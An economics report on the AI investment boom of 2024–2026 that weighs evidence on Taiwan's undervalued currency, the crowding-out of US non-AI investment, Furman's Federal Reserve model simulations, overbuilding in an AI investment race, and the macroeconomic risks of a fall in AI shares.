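### The dispute over Taiwan's currency

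An export boom usually pushes up a country's currency, as Australia's did, but the Taiwan dollar has risen surprisingly little. It gained 13 percent against the currencies of Taiwan's trading partners between the end of 1998 and October 2025.

*The Economist* argued in November 2025 that Taiwan's central bank has held the currency down for decades to protect exporters. A central bank can do this by buying foreign currency with money it creates. Taiwan's foreign reserves grew from $90 billion in 1998 to about $600 billion, or 72 percent of GDP. *The Economist* estimated that the New Taiwan dollar (NT$) was 55 percent undervalued against the US dollar, based on the price of a Big Mac adjusted for income.

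On this view, Taiwan avoids Dutch disease but has other problems. Households pay more for imported food and fuel, which works like a tax on consumers for the benefit of exporters. The newly created money lowers interest rates and pushes up house prices. Life insurers are also at risk, because they have promised savers about $960 billion and hold $700 billion of foreign assets, mostly American. If the NT$ rose sharply, those assets would lose value but the insurers would still owe savers just as much.

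The central bank rejects nearly all of this:

- **Valuation.** It says burger prices are a poor guide because they include local rents and wages. By the price of an iPhone, the NT$ is 17 percent overvalued.
- **Intervention.** It has bought and sold foreign currency to smooth large swings. It bought $39 billion in 2020, when money was flooding in, and sold about $32 billion between 2022 and 2024.
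- **Exports.** Taiwan's exports grew 34 percent in the first eleven months of 2025 while the NT$ rose 3 percent against the US dollar. South Korea's grew 2.9 percent while the won fell, so the bank concludes that demand for AI hardware matters far more than the exchange rate.
- **House prices.** It says it has withdrawn nearly all of the money it created, and that interest rates are low because inflation is low and saving is high.

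The bank's best evidence is its sales of foreign currency between 2022 and 2024. Those sales held the NT$ up, so the bank was not suppressing it through ordinary intervention in those years, when the AI boom began. The iPhone comparison is weaker. Apple sells the same phone everywhere at similar prices, so its price is a poor measure of whether local goods and services are cheap.

The bank's 13 percent rise is also not adjusted for inflation. Prices in Taiwan rose about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than in advanced economies until 2020, and 1.8 points more slowly after that. Adjusted for this difference, the currency ended up roughly a tenth lower than in 1998. Reilly found that the inflation-adjusted rate had been rising, especially after 2016 as chip exports grew rapidly, so it probably fell first and then partly recovered. The bank estimates Taiwan's overall price level in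 2025 at 44 percent of the American level, compared with 55 percent in South Korea and 63 percent in Japan. It presents this as evidence that the NT$ buys a lot at home, but an undervalued currency would produce the same figure.

But Taiwan's direct competitors let their currencies fall much further. Since 1998 the yen has lost 19 percent against the currencies of Japan's trading partners, so a Taiwanese machine-tool maker's currency has risen by roughly 40 percent relative to its Japanese rivals'. Even if the Taiwan dollar is weak by American standards, it can still be too strong for the firms that Taiwan's policy supposedly protects.

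The two sides also disagree about why so much money leaves Taiwan. *The Economist* says the central bank made it cheaper for life insurers to invest abroad by supplying them with US dollars through currency swaps, in which each side lends the other a currency for a set time. The bank answers that insurers went abroad because Taiwan has too few long-term bonds, and that the financial regulator, not the bank, loosened the limits on foreign investment. Both accounts could be true. Either way, Taiwan saves much of its windfall in foreign assets. This weakens the spending effect and would hold down the currency and local prices even if nobody intended it.

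A rise in the NT$ is a real danger to insurers, based on the central bank's figures. They had NT$22 trillion of overseas investments in September 2025, of which about NT$6.4 trillion was matched by foreign-currency policies, and they had hedged 59 percent of their exposure. If the hedges cover 59 percent of the remaining NT$15.6 trillion, a 10 percent rise in the NT$ would cost the insurers about NT$640 billion. Their reserve for exchange losses held NT$385 billion, so the rest would have to come out of their capital.

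The NT$ hardly rose, so it cannot have caused the decline of Taiwan's other exporters in the way the textbook describes. If it had risen with chip exports, machinery and textile firms would have faced the Australian problem as well as Chinese competition and American tariffs. Low-tech firms provide about 70 percent of Taiwan's manufacturing jobs, according to *The Economist*, so many of the people who pay more for imported food also work for employers that a stronger currency would hurt.

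## How much other activity has been displaced

Chinese competition, American tariffs and perhaps the chip boom hurt Taiwan's machinery makers, but nobody has worked out how much each one mattered. It is also hard to separate the causes in the United States, where AI spending rose while most other investment weakened.

Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent in 2026. In the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13 percent after adjusting for costs. Factory building fell 22 percent. Power construction, some of which probably serves data centres, rose 6 percent.

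Non-AI investment still rose by a little over a tenth in dollar terms over this period, though most of that increase probably reflects higher prices. Its share of GDP fell by 0.7 points because the economy grew faster, by about a sixth in dollar terms. In an economy of about $33.6 trillion, the size Furman's figures imply, 0.7 points is worth roughly $235 billion a year.

Furman's measure counts software as non-AI investment, although companies buy a lot of software because of AI. In Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026), Chinn removes software, information equipment, data centres and power structures from business investment and finds that the rest is below its recent peak. According to newspaper figures quoted on the blog The Dangerous Economist (2026), investment in early 2026 grew 43 percent in technology equipment and 23 percent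 in software, but fell in housing, business structures and transport equipment. If software counted as AI spending, the fall in everything else would be larger than 0.7 points.

### What a flat total can mean

By Furman's narrow measure, AI spending is 1.3 percent of GDP above its old trend, so the 0.7-point fall in other investment offsets a little over half of the increase. This fits McKay's observation, in Horwich, that total private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. Total investment grew in the 1990s and the 2010s.

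The flat total could mean that AI displaced other activity or that it filled the gap left by a housing slump. Horwich gives three reasons for the weakness in housing and other construction: interest rates that were already high because of inflation, higher costs for building inputs, and money going to data centres instead. Only the last two involve AI.

### Krugman's two booms and Harris's essay

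Krugman makes his case in *AI Versus Everything Else* by comparing technology investment with other investment in two booms. Both grew in the 1990s, but since 2023 technology investment has surged while other investment has weakened. If technology booms normally lifted other investment, the recent weakness would need a special explanation. Krugman's is that the United States lacks the foreign money it had in the 1990s.

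He saw things differently in October 2025. In *Why Aren't We Partying Like It's 1999?* he noted that spending on information-processing equipment and software had already matched its 1999 peak as a share of GDP. But in a passage quoted by Goddard (2025), he wrote that AI investment was offsetting the drag from tariffs and that the country would probably be in recession without it. The two views are compatible if the economy reached full employment in between. Unemployment fell from about 4.4 percent in the autumn of 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later, which is a small change to explain such a different view. The rise in interest rates during 2026 probably did more to change his mind.

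Two booms are also a very small sample. The 1990s boom did not follow a pandemic, a burst of subsidised factory building or a sharp rise in tariffs, and any of these could have weakened other investment even without the AI boom.

Jennifer Harris, a former economic official in the Biden administration, goes further in a June 2026 New York Times essay. She argues that AI is partly causing the economy's weakness because it takes so much of the country's land, talent, chips, building materials and, above all, money. Her examples of displaced activity include housing, factory investment, venture capital and finance for mid-sized businesses. Many economists think instead that AI is keeping a weak economy afloat. The same month, West (2026) warned the Senate Banking Committee of a possible crowding-out effect as AI companies turned to credit.

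Harris's most striking evidence comes from Jason Thomas, head of research at the investment firm Carlyle, who suggested in January that data centres could soon absorb virtually all the private money available for new investment outside housing. New investment here means adding to the stock of buildings and machines. Most investment replaces those that wear out, so AI can take a large share of new investment while remaining a modest share of the total. But the money available isn't fixed, because higher interest rates encourage saving and attract foreign money. Thomas's estimate is therefore a better guide to how much AI could push up interest rates than to how many other projects it would displace.

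The strongest evidence of displacement on Harris's list is probably factory investment, which fell sharply during the AI boom. Venture capital and housing are weaker evidence, since funding for other start-ups fell only modestly in 2025 and housing had slumped before most of the AI money arrived.

*A Quick Refresher on Markets*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects Harris's argument. It argues that money goes to whoever offers the best return for the risk, and that more will come from abroad if AI uses up American capital. It accepts that AI may be making capital more expensive but says that nobody has a right to cheap capital. The dispute is partly about whether displacement matters. Moving money from offices to data centres makes the country richer if AI investors are right about their returns, but if they are wrong, the country has given up useful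 buildings for servers that will be obsolete in a few years.

The claim about foreign money is easier to check. The overall trade deficit has hardly changed, so net inflows cannot have risen much.

Harris proposes discounted lending for housing, start-ups, energy infrastructure and critical supply chains. At full employment, cheap loans for housebuilders would not create more electricians or more savings. The Federal Reserve would have to keep rates higher for borrowers without a discount, and they would be squeezed instead. Her plan makes more sense as a way to choose which sectors shrink.

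### Why Goldman thinks both claims are exaggerated

According to Axios, an August 2026 note by Goldman's Rindels and Mericle suggests that two popular claims are exaggerated: that AI accounts for much of US growth, and that it crowds out a great deal of other activity.

Failing to subtract imports explains much of why people overestimate both what AI adds to growth and what it takes from other producers. According to figures on The Dangerous Economist, computer spending accounted for 1.7 percentage points of the 2 percent growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports.

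Imported servers still use up savings. Goldman's estimate of $10 billion in lost non-AI investment covers only this effect, leaving out the displacement of other technology spending and other construction, which Goldman also sees. The note came out before long-term interest rates jumped in September.

Simple growth accounting also ignores the growth that other sectors might have supplied without the AI boom. Furman calculated in 2025 that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of that year. But according to Fortune (2025), he thought that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower without the boom, and that other sectors might then have made up very roughly half of the lost growth.

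Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 would have been about 0.5 percentage points smaller if spending on data centres, power structures, information equipment, software, and research and development had kept growing at its 2011–2022 pace. They changed only AI-related spending and held everything else fixed, so their estimate of the boom's contribution assumes that it displaced no other activity.

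### Furman's simulated economy without the boom

Furman's November 2026 study accounts for how the rest of the economy responds to AI spending. He used FRB/US, the model Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. The model has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data.

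He added the extra AI spending to the model, starting in mid-2024 and reaching 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and compared the result with a simulation that left it out. He then added the stock-market boom. The table gives his results. One column is calculated from his assumption that 25 percent of the extra spending pays for American production.

| Case | Extra AI spending, share of GDP | Part spent on American production | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment, in points |
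|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-out alone, third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | 0.3% | +0.3% | −0.1 |
| Build-out and stock market, third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | 0.3% | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Build-out stays at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | 1.6% | 0.4% | +0.45% | −0.25 |
| Build-out grows by 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | about 2.6% | 0.65% | +0.7% | −0.35 |

In the three cases without the stock market, GDP rises by about as much as the AI companies spend on American production, so the rest of the economy, taken together, produces about as much as it would have without the boom. Builders and engineers spend their extra wages, which raises output elsewhere, but higher interest rates lower it by a similar amount. Housing and other investment can therefore fall a good deal in the model, with higher consumption making up for it.

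**Interest rates and housing.** Furman assumes that the Federal Reserve follows an inertial policy rule, moving its interest rate gradually as output and inflation change. In a common version of this rule, the rate moves 15 percent of the way to a target each quarter, and the target rises by one percentage point for each percent that output exceeds its sustainable level. If the boom pushed output above that level by a steadily growing amount, reaching 0.6 percent after nine quarters, the rule would have raised the short-term rate by about 0.3 percentage points, plus a further amount for inflation.

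Furman says the higher rates hold back housing. Mortgage rates usually move less than the short-term rate, so in this example they would have risen by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. If each point on the mortgage rate cuts homebuilding by 10 percent, the boom would have reduced it by 1 to 2 percent. This estimate illustrates the rule and does not come from Furman's simulation, but it suggests that this channel alone is too weak to explain the housing slump.

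Several assumptions affect how much displacement the simulation can produce:

- **The baseline.** Furman measures extra spending from its 2015–2022 trend. Soto and colleagues warn that a trend from before the boom becomes a less reliable guide as other changes accumulate.
- **Imports.** Furman thinks the imported share could be higher than 75 percent, which would make the effect on GDP smaller.
- **Expectations.** People in the simulation form expectations from past patterns in the data. If investors instead looked ahead to years of heavy AI spending, long-term interest rates would rise sooner and hurt housing earlier.
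- **Productivity.** The simulation leaves out any gains from using AI, which would raise the economy's capacity and ease the squeeze.
- **Shortages.** FRB/US treats workers as one national pool and has no market for electricians, transformers or memory chips. It cannot show a housebuilder losing a crew to a data centre.

The last assumption probably makes the simulation understate displacement in construction, and the treatment of trade may make it understate displacement of investment as a whole. Furman finds the overall trade balance roughly unchanged, so Americans seem to be financing nearly all of the boom themselves, partly by investing less in other things. His import share, by contrast, implies that foreigners finance most of it.

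This is the best argument that displacement has been larger than the simulation implies. But tariffs may also have reduced other imports, so AI may not be the only cause.

Rising share prices can also displace investment, because shareholders' spending competes with it for the same workers and savings. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that gains in share prices caused about half of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025. Consumption is about two thirds of GDP, so that is roughly 0.7 percent of GDP, as much as the fall in the non-AI investment share. Only part of those gains came from AI companies. Still, some of the investment that AI displaced may have made room for consumer spending rather than data centres.

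### From $10 billion to $235 billion

The fall in non-AI investment as a share of GDP is equivalent to $235 billion, and Goldman's $10 billion is about 4 percent of that. Part of the gap arises because a larger GDP lowers the share even if no one cancels a project. If the boom and the stock market have raised GDP by 0.6 percent, as in Furman's simulation, the same non-AI investment would now be 16.7 percent of GDP instead of 16.8, which accounts for about $34 billion of the $235 billion.

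The table adds the channels that can be estimated from earlier evidence. The low column assumes that AI raised corporate borrowing costs only as much as Goldman estimates and that weak demand, not a lack of workers, held back homebuilding. The high column assumes that AI caused a quarter of the 1.3-point rise in mortgage rates since February 2026 and that business borrowers faced the same increase.

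| Channel | Low | High | Where the high figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment lost to higher borrowing costs | $10 billion | $65 billion | Goldman's two numbers, scaled up to 0.3 points |
| Homes lost to higher mortgage rates | – | $30 billion | A 3 percent cut in about $900 billion of homebuilding |
| Homes lost because builders lacked workers | – | $12 billion | Oxford Economics' upper estimate of 45,000 missing workers |
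| Total | $10 billion | $107 billion | |

The high total is about 45 percent of $235 billion. This is an overestimate because it includes the full effect of higher rates, which takes more than a few months to reach building sites. It also counts some houses twice, once as lost to a lack of buyers and again as lost to a lack of builders.

The table leaves out lost school and warehouse projects, software that companies gave up to pay for AI tokens, and any investment lost at steelmakers, who, according to Horwich, blame data centres for higher electricity costs. None of these has a reliable dollar figure. These losses would have to be very large to bring the total near $235 billion, so other causes probably explain more than half of the fall.

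### Other causes and when they began

Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, noticed early that business investment outside AI was weak. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* he calls this "hardly shocking", given uncertainty over tariffs, the scale of deportations, doubts about the Federal Reserve's independence and a budget law that put upward pressure on interest rates. The timing of each alternative to crowding out is a rough test of how much of the weakness it can explain.

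In August 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for chip factories and clean-energy plants. Spending on factory construction roughly tripled between 2021 and mid-2024, then began to fall as companies finished their projects. This decline would have come at about the same time without AI.

Factories made up roughly 40 percent of the private building in Furman's group a year ago. If that share is right, the 22 percent fall in factory building accounts for about 9 points of the group's 13 percent decline, and the other buildings fell by about 7 percent on average. The factory boom also inflated the 2023–24 baseline. If factory building was worth about 0.75 percent of GDP in those years and about 0.5 percent now, its decline explains around 0.25 of the 0.7 points, or more than $80 billion a year.

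AI spending could still have discouraged the next round of factory building by raising the price of electricians and power. But the end of the factory boom may also have helped data-centre construction, since it freed specialist crews just as developers needed them.

The rise in interest rates can't easily explain a fall in housing from its 2023–24 level. Housing stalled almost as soon as rates rose in 2022, and mortgage rates already averaged about 6.8 percent in 2023–24, so that baseline includes much of the effect.

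The rate rises could have continued to reduce investment afterwards because buildings take a long time to build. Developers who started apartment blocks in 2021, when interest rates were low, were still spending on them in 2023. By the time they finished, few had started new ones. This delayed effect probably explains part of the fall in investment in 2025, but it should have faded by 2026.

Even with the jump in the autumn, mortgage rates in 2026 have probably averaged about what they did in the baseline years, so AI could have raised them only if they would otherwise have been lower. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) reported in May that housing activity seemed to be speeding up despite higher mortgage rates, possibly because of stock-market wealth, and that manufacturers and builders were hiring. Home building then fell in the third quarter, so if AI did crowd out housing through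 interest rates, most of the effect probably came after the spring of 2026.

The broad tariff increases that began in the spring of 2025 made imported machinery and steel more expensive, and companies unsure of next year's rates had good reason to postpone building factories or buying trucks. As in Taiwan, the exemption for chips and servers could have produced a two-speed economy without any crowding out. The tariffs fit the declines in transport equipment and factories well, but they explain less about offices, whose owners had struggled with vacancies since the pandemic led many staff to work from home.

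**Lower immigration.** Deportations rose in 2025. They removed construction workers and reduced the number of people looking for homes, and both effects could lower homebuilding.

In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (2026), the economist Noah Smith responds to Krugman's argument that non-residential construction spending had "basically flatlined" despite the AI boom. Smith points out that construction employment has grown since late 2022, both in total and as a share of the workforce. He thinks deportations explain a pause in 2025, and he finds the largest job gains in the trades that data centres need.

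Smith's job figures show that the construction workforce is growing, so it can supply some data-centre crews without taking workers from other projects. But Krugman's figures show that total construction spending has been flat, so if data-centre building has grown quickly, other building must have shrunk. Both can be true if the new workers are mostly specialists, which would leave housebuilders short of electricians even as the industry as a whole hires.

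| Cause | Began | Fits well | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High interest rates | 2022 | The housing slump | A further fall after 2023–24 |
| End of the factory boom | Mid-2024 | Factories | Housing, offices and warehouses |
| AI build-out | Mid-2024 | Electricians' pay, memory prices, part of the 2026 rise in rates | Homebuilders cutting prices to find buyers |
| Tariffs | Spring 2025 | Trucks, machinery and factories | Offices |
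| Lower immigration | 2025 | Homebuilding | Rising construction employment |

The factory boom ended just as Furman's extra AI spending began, so a simple before-and-after comparison will wrongly attribute to AI the drop in factory construction as existing projects neared completion. This is probably the most important correction to the case that AI is the main cause. That case is stronger for 2026 than for 2024 or 2025, because by then AI companies were borrowing heavily and interest rates were rising again.

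### Evidence that would separate the causes

Higher prices for shared inputs can be a sign of displacement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board found price increases in sectors that supply data centres directly, such as memory chips, but only small and mixed effects on the labour market. They did most of the work in June, so the results provide little evidence about the autumn.

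*Markets and the Fed Are Trying to Cool the AI Boom* (Sen, 2026) quotes John Williams, president of the New York Fed, who said in late September that the cost of goods needed for AI was starting to affect the prices of other products. Two days later, Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said that AI demand had contributed to rising goods prices. Neither claimed that AI was the only cause. Minutes quoted in the Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) list AI demand, the conflict in the Middle East and tariffs as reasons inflation might stay high.

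For construction, contractors' bids on ordinary projects would be the most useful data for telling whether data centres are displacing other building. If data centres are taking the crews, bids for schools and warehouses should rise while fewer are built. If owners want fewer buildings, contractors should cut their bids to win work. Goldman found that margins on data centres are more than twice those on other projects, but that fits both explanations, since the gap could come from high margins on data centres or low margins elsewhere.

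Records of individual projects would help show whether factories were displaced. A researcher could list the plants that companies announced in 2022 and 2023 and see which opened, which were cancelled and what reasons the companies gave. A factory that opened on schedule was not displaced, even though construction spending falls when it is finished. A factory cancelled because it could not get a grid connection, in a county where three data centres had just received theirs, would be much better evidence of crowding out. Repeating the county study by Alvarez and colleagues for 2024 to 2026, with separate figures for factories, homes and offices, would show whether displacement is local.

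Interest rates need a different test, because they affect every county at once. Researchers could measure how Treasury yields move in the hours after a hyperscaler raises its spending plans or sells a large bond, and compare this with the moves after news about oil, tariffs or the federal deficit. Economists already study bond yields around major AI announcements, according to Horwich, but they interpret the results as changes in people's expectations of future wealth. Bond sales would better isolate the demand for savings, since investors learn little from a sale about what AI can do. But investors expect many of these sales, so yields may have moved weeks earlier.

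Germany and Canada offer another comparison, since they also faced the oil shock and rising long-term rates but have built far fewer data centres relative to their economies. If investment outside AI fell there by about as much as in the United States, after allowing for their exposure to American tariffs, most of the American fall probably has little to do with data centres. If it held up there, the American fall would be due to conditions in the United States, and the AI boom would be one of the main possible causes. The comparison is imperfect because AI borrowing may have raised interest rates in Germany and Canada too.

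## Whether the race overbuilds, and what follows if spending falls

Suppose AI displaces $107 billion a year of other activity, the high estimate for the measurable channels. The country loses only if the displaced projects would have been worth more than the data centres. A company that expects to earn 12 percent on a data centre can outbid a developer who expects 6 percent on an office block. If both forecasts are right, moving $100 million from the office to the data centre raises the country's income by $6 million a year.

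The American Action Forum replied to Jennifer Harris that nobody has a right to cheap capital. If housing or energy infrastructure is a bigger priority, the Forum asks, why doesn't it offer a higher return? The Forum also expects investors to correct their mistakes by moving money out of AI if it earns less than they now expect. It thinks governments choose investments worse than investors do, citing examples such as Amtrak and Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee.

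### When the highest bidder is not the best use

This argument can hold even when data centres raise prices for other buyers. When a data centre bids up electricians' pay, the housebuilder loses roughly what the electrician gains. But the argument holds only if investors pay the full cost of what they use and earn only what their project adds.

Tax law slightly favours AI over offices and warehouses, but not over manufacturing. Under the 2025 budget law, a company can deduct the whole price of a server from its taxable profit in the year it installs it. At a 21 percent tax rate, that saves $21 at once on every $100. An office developer has to spread the deduction over 39 years, so the tax saving on $100 is worth about $7.60 today at a 7 percent discount rate. Factory machines and many new factory buildings get the same treatment as servers. Owner-occupied houses have tax advantages of their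 own.

Costs that fall on other people are a stronger objection. Utility customers who pay for a substation built for a data centre that never opens lose money that nobody else gains. Data centres that run their own gas turbines also pollute the air around them. But billing the customers who cause these costs would fix most of them, and they look small beside the $8.2 billion price of a campus.

The most serious objection is that AI companies may be competing for a few dominant positions. If so, part of a company's return comes from customers it takes from rivals, and that part adds nothing to the country's income.

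### The investment race

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models the boom as a contest in which firms commit money to win a share of a market where a few winners take most of the revenue. In the model, each firm ignores how its spending affects the others.

A simplified example, much cruder than the BIS model, shows why this leads to overbuilding. Five firms share the industry's revenue in proportion to their spending. Total revenue grows with total spending, but ever more slowly:

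revenue = 40 × √(total spending), in billions of dollars

| | Each firm spends | Total spending | Total revenue | Joint profit | One firm's extra $10bn earns it | The same $10bn earns the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the five together | $80bn | $400bn | $800bn | $400bn | $17.8bn | $9.9bn |
| Where the race ends | $259bn | $1,296bn | $1,440bn | $144bn | $10.0bn | $5.5bn |

In the first row, the industry as a whole has no reason to spend more, because another $10 billion would bring in just under $10 billion. But a single firm that spent the extra $10 billion would bring in $17.8 billion, including $7.9 billion taken from its rivals' revenue. All five firms therefore keep spending until an extra $10 billion brings in only $10 billion for the firm that spends it. By then they are spending more than three times as much as in the first row and making about a third of the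 profit. A firm that held back alone would lose customers to the others.

Firms overspend more when demand is less elastic, meaning that cheaper computing attracts fewer new users. New capacity then adds little revenue and mostly moves customers from one firm to another. In the example, doubling total spending raises revenue by 41 percent, and the five firms spend 3.2 times the best total. If doubling raised revenue by only 23 percent, they would spend 4.5 times that total.

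The example counts only the firms' profits, while the BIS paper counts returns to society, including customers' gains, so its estimates of overspending are lower. Investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level in a baseline described in the paper as conservative, and about three times the efficient level where demand is less elastic. At the baseline ratio, about $250 billion of the roughly $755 billion that five large technology companies planned to spend worldwide in 2026 would be excessive. The other two thirds would still be worthwhile, so even this model gives no reason to reverse all the displacement of other activity.

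**Debt and fire sales.** Overspending wastes money, but borrowing makes the end of the boom disruptive. Suppose a firm buys $100 billion of servers with its own cash and demand disappoints. It loses money but keeps the servers running, because selling computing time still covers the electricity. If it borrowed $70 billion and its lenders demand repayment, it may have to sell the servers. The only buyers are other AI companies with the same problem, so the servers might sell for $40 billion, leaving the lenders with a $30 billion loss. The low price also reduces the value of the collateral for other loans backed by servers, which can force more sales. Firms that committed early to get a head start are more exposed because they can no longer cancel.

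The companies also own parts of one another. A chipmaker may invest $10 billion in an AI developer that then spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports more revenue, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer. Frost, Kansal and colleagues found in *Circular relationships among AI firms* (2026) that 55 percent of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Pairs of firms that also traded with each other accounted for 46 percent of the value of deals between AI firms. Firms can have good reasons for these deals, such as securing scarce chips or backing a business that outsiders can't judge. But in the BIS model, stress at one firm can spread along these links, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the network.

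The model's figures come from company accounts and disclosed deals. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses the same kind of model to compare two outcomes for total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In the first, AI brings in all the revenue firms hoped for, while in the second its productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. The industry's surplus shrinks as commitments grow, and it can turn negative in the second outcome. On S&P Global's figures, six companies alone will have spent more than $2.6 trillion by the end of 2027, and at that year's pace they would pass $4.5 trillion during 2029.

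The result depends most on the assumption that a few firms will take most of the market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have shared the cloud business for more than a decade without one driving out the others. If AI turns out the same way, firms lose less by coming second and have less reason to race. Firms can also invest too little, because inventors usually capture little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of it. If other firms learn a great deal from the leaders' work, the efficient level of AI investment could be well above what the leaders would choose.

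Large productivity gains would make up for overbuilding only if firms had not expected them, because expected gains raise the efficient level of spending and firms' actual spending in the same proportion. In the square-root example, if computing earned 22 percent more than firms had expected, spending at 1.5 times the efficient level would turn out about right. Spending at three times the efficient level would require earnings 73 percent above expectations. The BIS paper concludes that the boom can last only if AI delivers strong productivity gains.

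### What the spending implies about productivity

The spending can also be evidence of what AI will be worth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that companies would not risk bankruptcy unless they expected very large profits. Five firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) spent $155 billion in 2022 and may spend $1,090 billion in 2027.

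In the model, a firm adds equipment until the last dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require, so the amount of equipment it wants is proportional to how productive the equipment is. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, spending $155 billion a year maintains a stock of $620 billion. Spending $1,090 billion instead raises that stock to $1,555 billion, or 2.5 times as much, so the firms must believe that AI has become about 2.5 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter's own calibration gives 2.7.

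That one jump would add 5 percentage points to GDP growth between now and 2030, or about $1.7 trillion a year at today's prices, far more than $107 billion of displaced activity. With further jumps, which they give a 50 percent chance a year for two years, the gain reaches 58 points and AI makes up 39 percent of the economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu, working from studies of individual tasks, estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years.

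Inferring productivity gains from investment depends on the firms' judgement, and a race makes the inference less reliable. At the end of the five-firm example, the last $10 billion also breaks even for the firm that spends it, yet it adds only $5.5 billion to the industry's revenue. Investment therefore reflects what firms expect to earn for themselves, including what they expect to take from each other. If spending in 2027 is 1.5 times the efficient level, the same arithmetic implies that productivity has risen by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.5. The gain is still substantial, at a factor of 1.3, if spending is three times the efficient level.

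Firms have also overinvested together before. The BIS lists the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each followed a real breakthrough that attracted more capital than it could repay, and each ended in a recession.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors were less sure by the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). It was slightly lower on 4 December, at 24,187, according to Xinhua (December 2026). An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported (December 2026).

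Spending plans for 2026 barely moved, apart from the small cut at Microsoft. Nvidia, which makes most AI processors, reported on 17 November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion (Xinhua, November 2026). But orders usually lag behind share prices, so these figures are a poor guide to 2027.

A slowdown might even be good for the boom. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance could*, quotes a Wall Street veteran who considers the current constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". The BIS model, in which larger booms end in deeper busts, supports this view. Jared Bernstein, who advised President Biden, is less hopeful. He told Krugman and Furman in November that AI is probably a bubble, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’* (2026). Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, think each part of the industry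 should be judged separately. They see solid revenue behind the large chip and cloud companies, and bubble-like prices for some private AI developers, application start-ups and speculative data-centre projects.

### From cancelled orders to lost jobs

If AI spending fell back to its old trend, about $440 billion a year of purchases would disappear. If Furman's import share holds, roughly $330 billion of that would be foreign equipment and $110 billion American production. Server orders would probably fall first. Builders would stay busy for longer, because a half-finished data centre is worth very little and most owners would complete it.

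At most about 400,000 people in the US construction industry work on data centres. Losing half of those jobs would hurt electricians and the towns around the sites, but that is only about one American job in 800. A fall in spending would hit Taiwan much harder, because its factories make most of the world's AI servers.

In the United States, falling share prices would probably do more damage than cancelled orders. Household wealth would be about $3 trillion lower if the stock market failed to recover in the fourth quarter, according to Econbrowser. Bivens considers a loss of $10 trillion. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, examine falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500 and find that consumption now responds more strongly to share prices than it used to.

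The table shows how such losses would affect consumption. The last three rows assume that households own about $60 trillion of shares and cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, the estimate Econbrowser uses.

| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Cut in yearly consumption | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery in late 2026 (Econbrowser) | $3 trillion | $81 billion | 0.2% |
| Bivens's case, at 2 cents per dollar | $10 trillion | $200 billion | 0.6% |
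| 25 percent | $15 trillion | $405 billion | 1.2% |
| 35 percent | $21 trillion | $567 billion | 1.7% |
| 50 percent | $30 trillion | $810 billion | 2.4% |

Consumption grew 2.5 percent in the year to September, so the first two cases would slow its growth without reversing it. A 50 percent fall would take about 3.5 percent off consumption, more than a normal year's growth. Bivens points out that the 2008 crisis was worse for a given loss of wealth because about half the loss was in housing, and people cut spending two or three times as much when their homes lose value as when their shares do. But shares are now 35 percent of household net worth, compared with 26 percent at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to *互联网泡沫+次贷危机* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The richest 1 percent of households own more than half of the shares and funds that individuals hold, so they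 would take most of the loss directly. Other households would be affected through the jobs that the richest households' spending supports.

### Furman's simulation in reverse

Furman also used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate what would happen if the build-out stopped and the stock-market gains from AI disappeared. Because the model is nearly symmetric, the result is roughly the reverse of the boom's effects, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. He describes this as "nothing resembling a recession".

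He trusts the model as a starting point because it is internally consistent and plausible, but he warns that a full answer needs several methods. One good reason to expect a small effect is that most of the cancelled spending would be on foreign goods. Another is that, in the model, the Federal Reserve lowers interest rates when demand weakens, which brings back some of the housing and other investment that the boom had held down.

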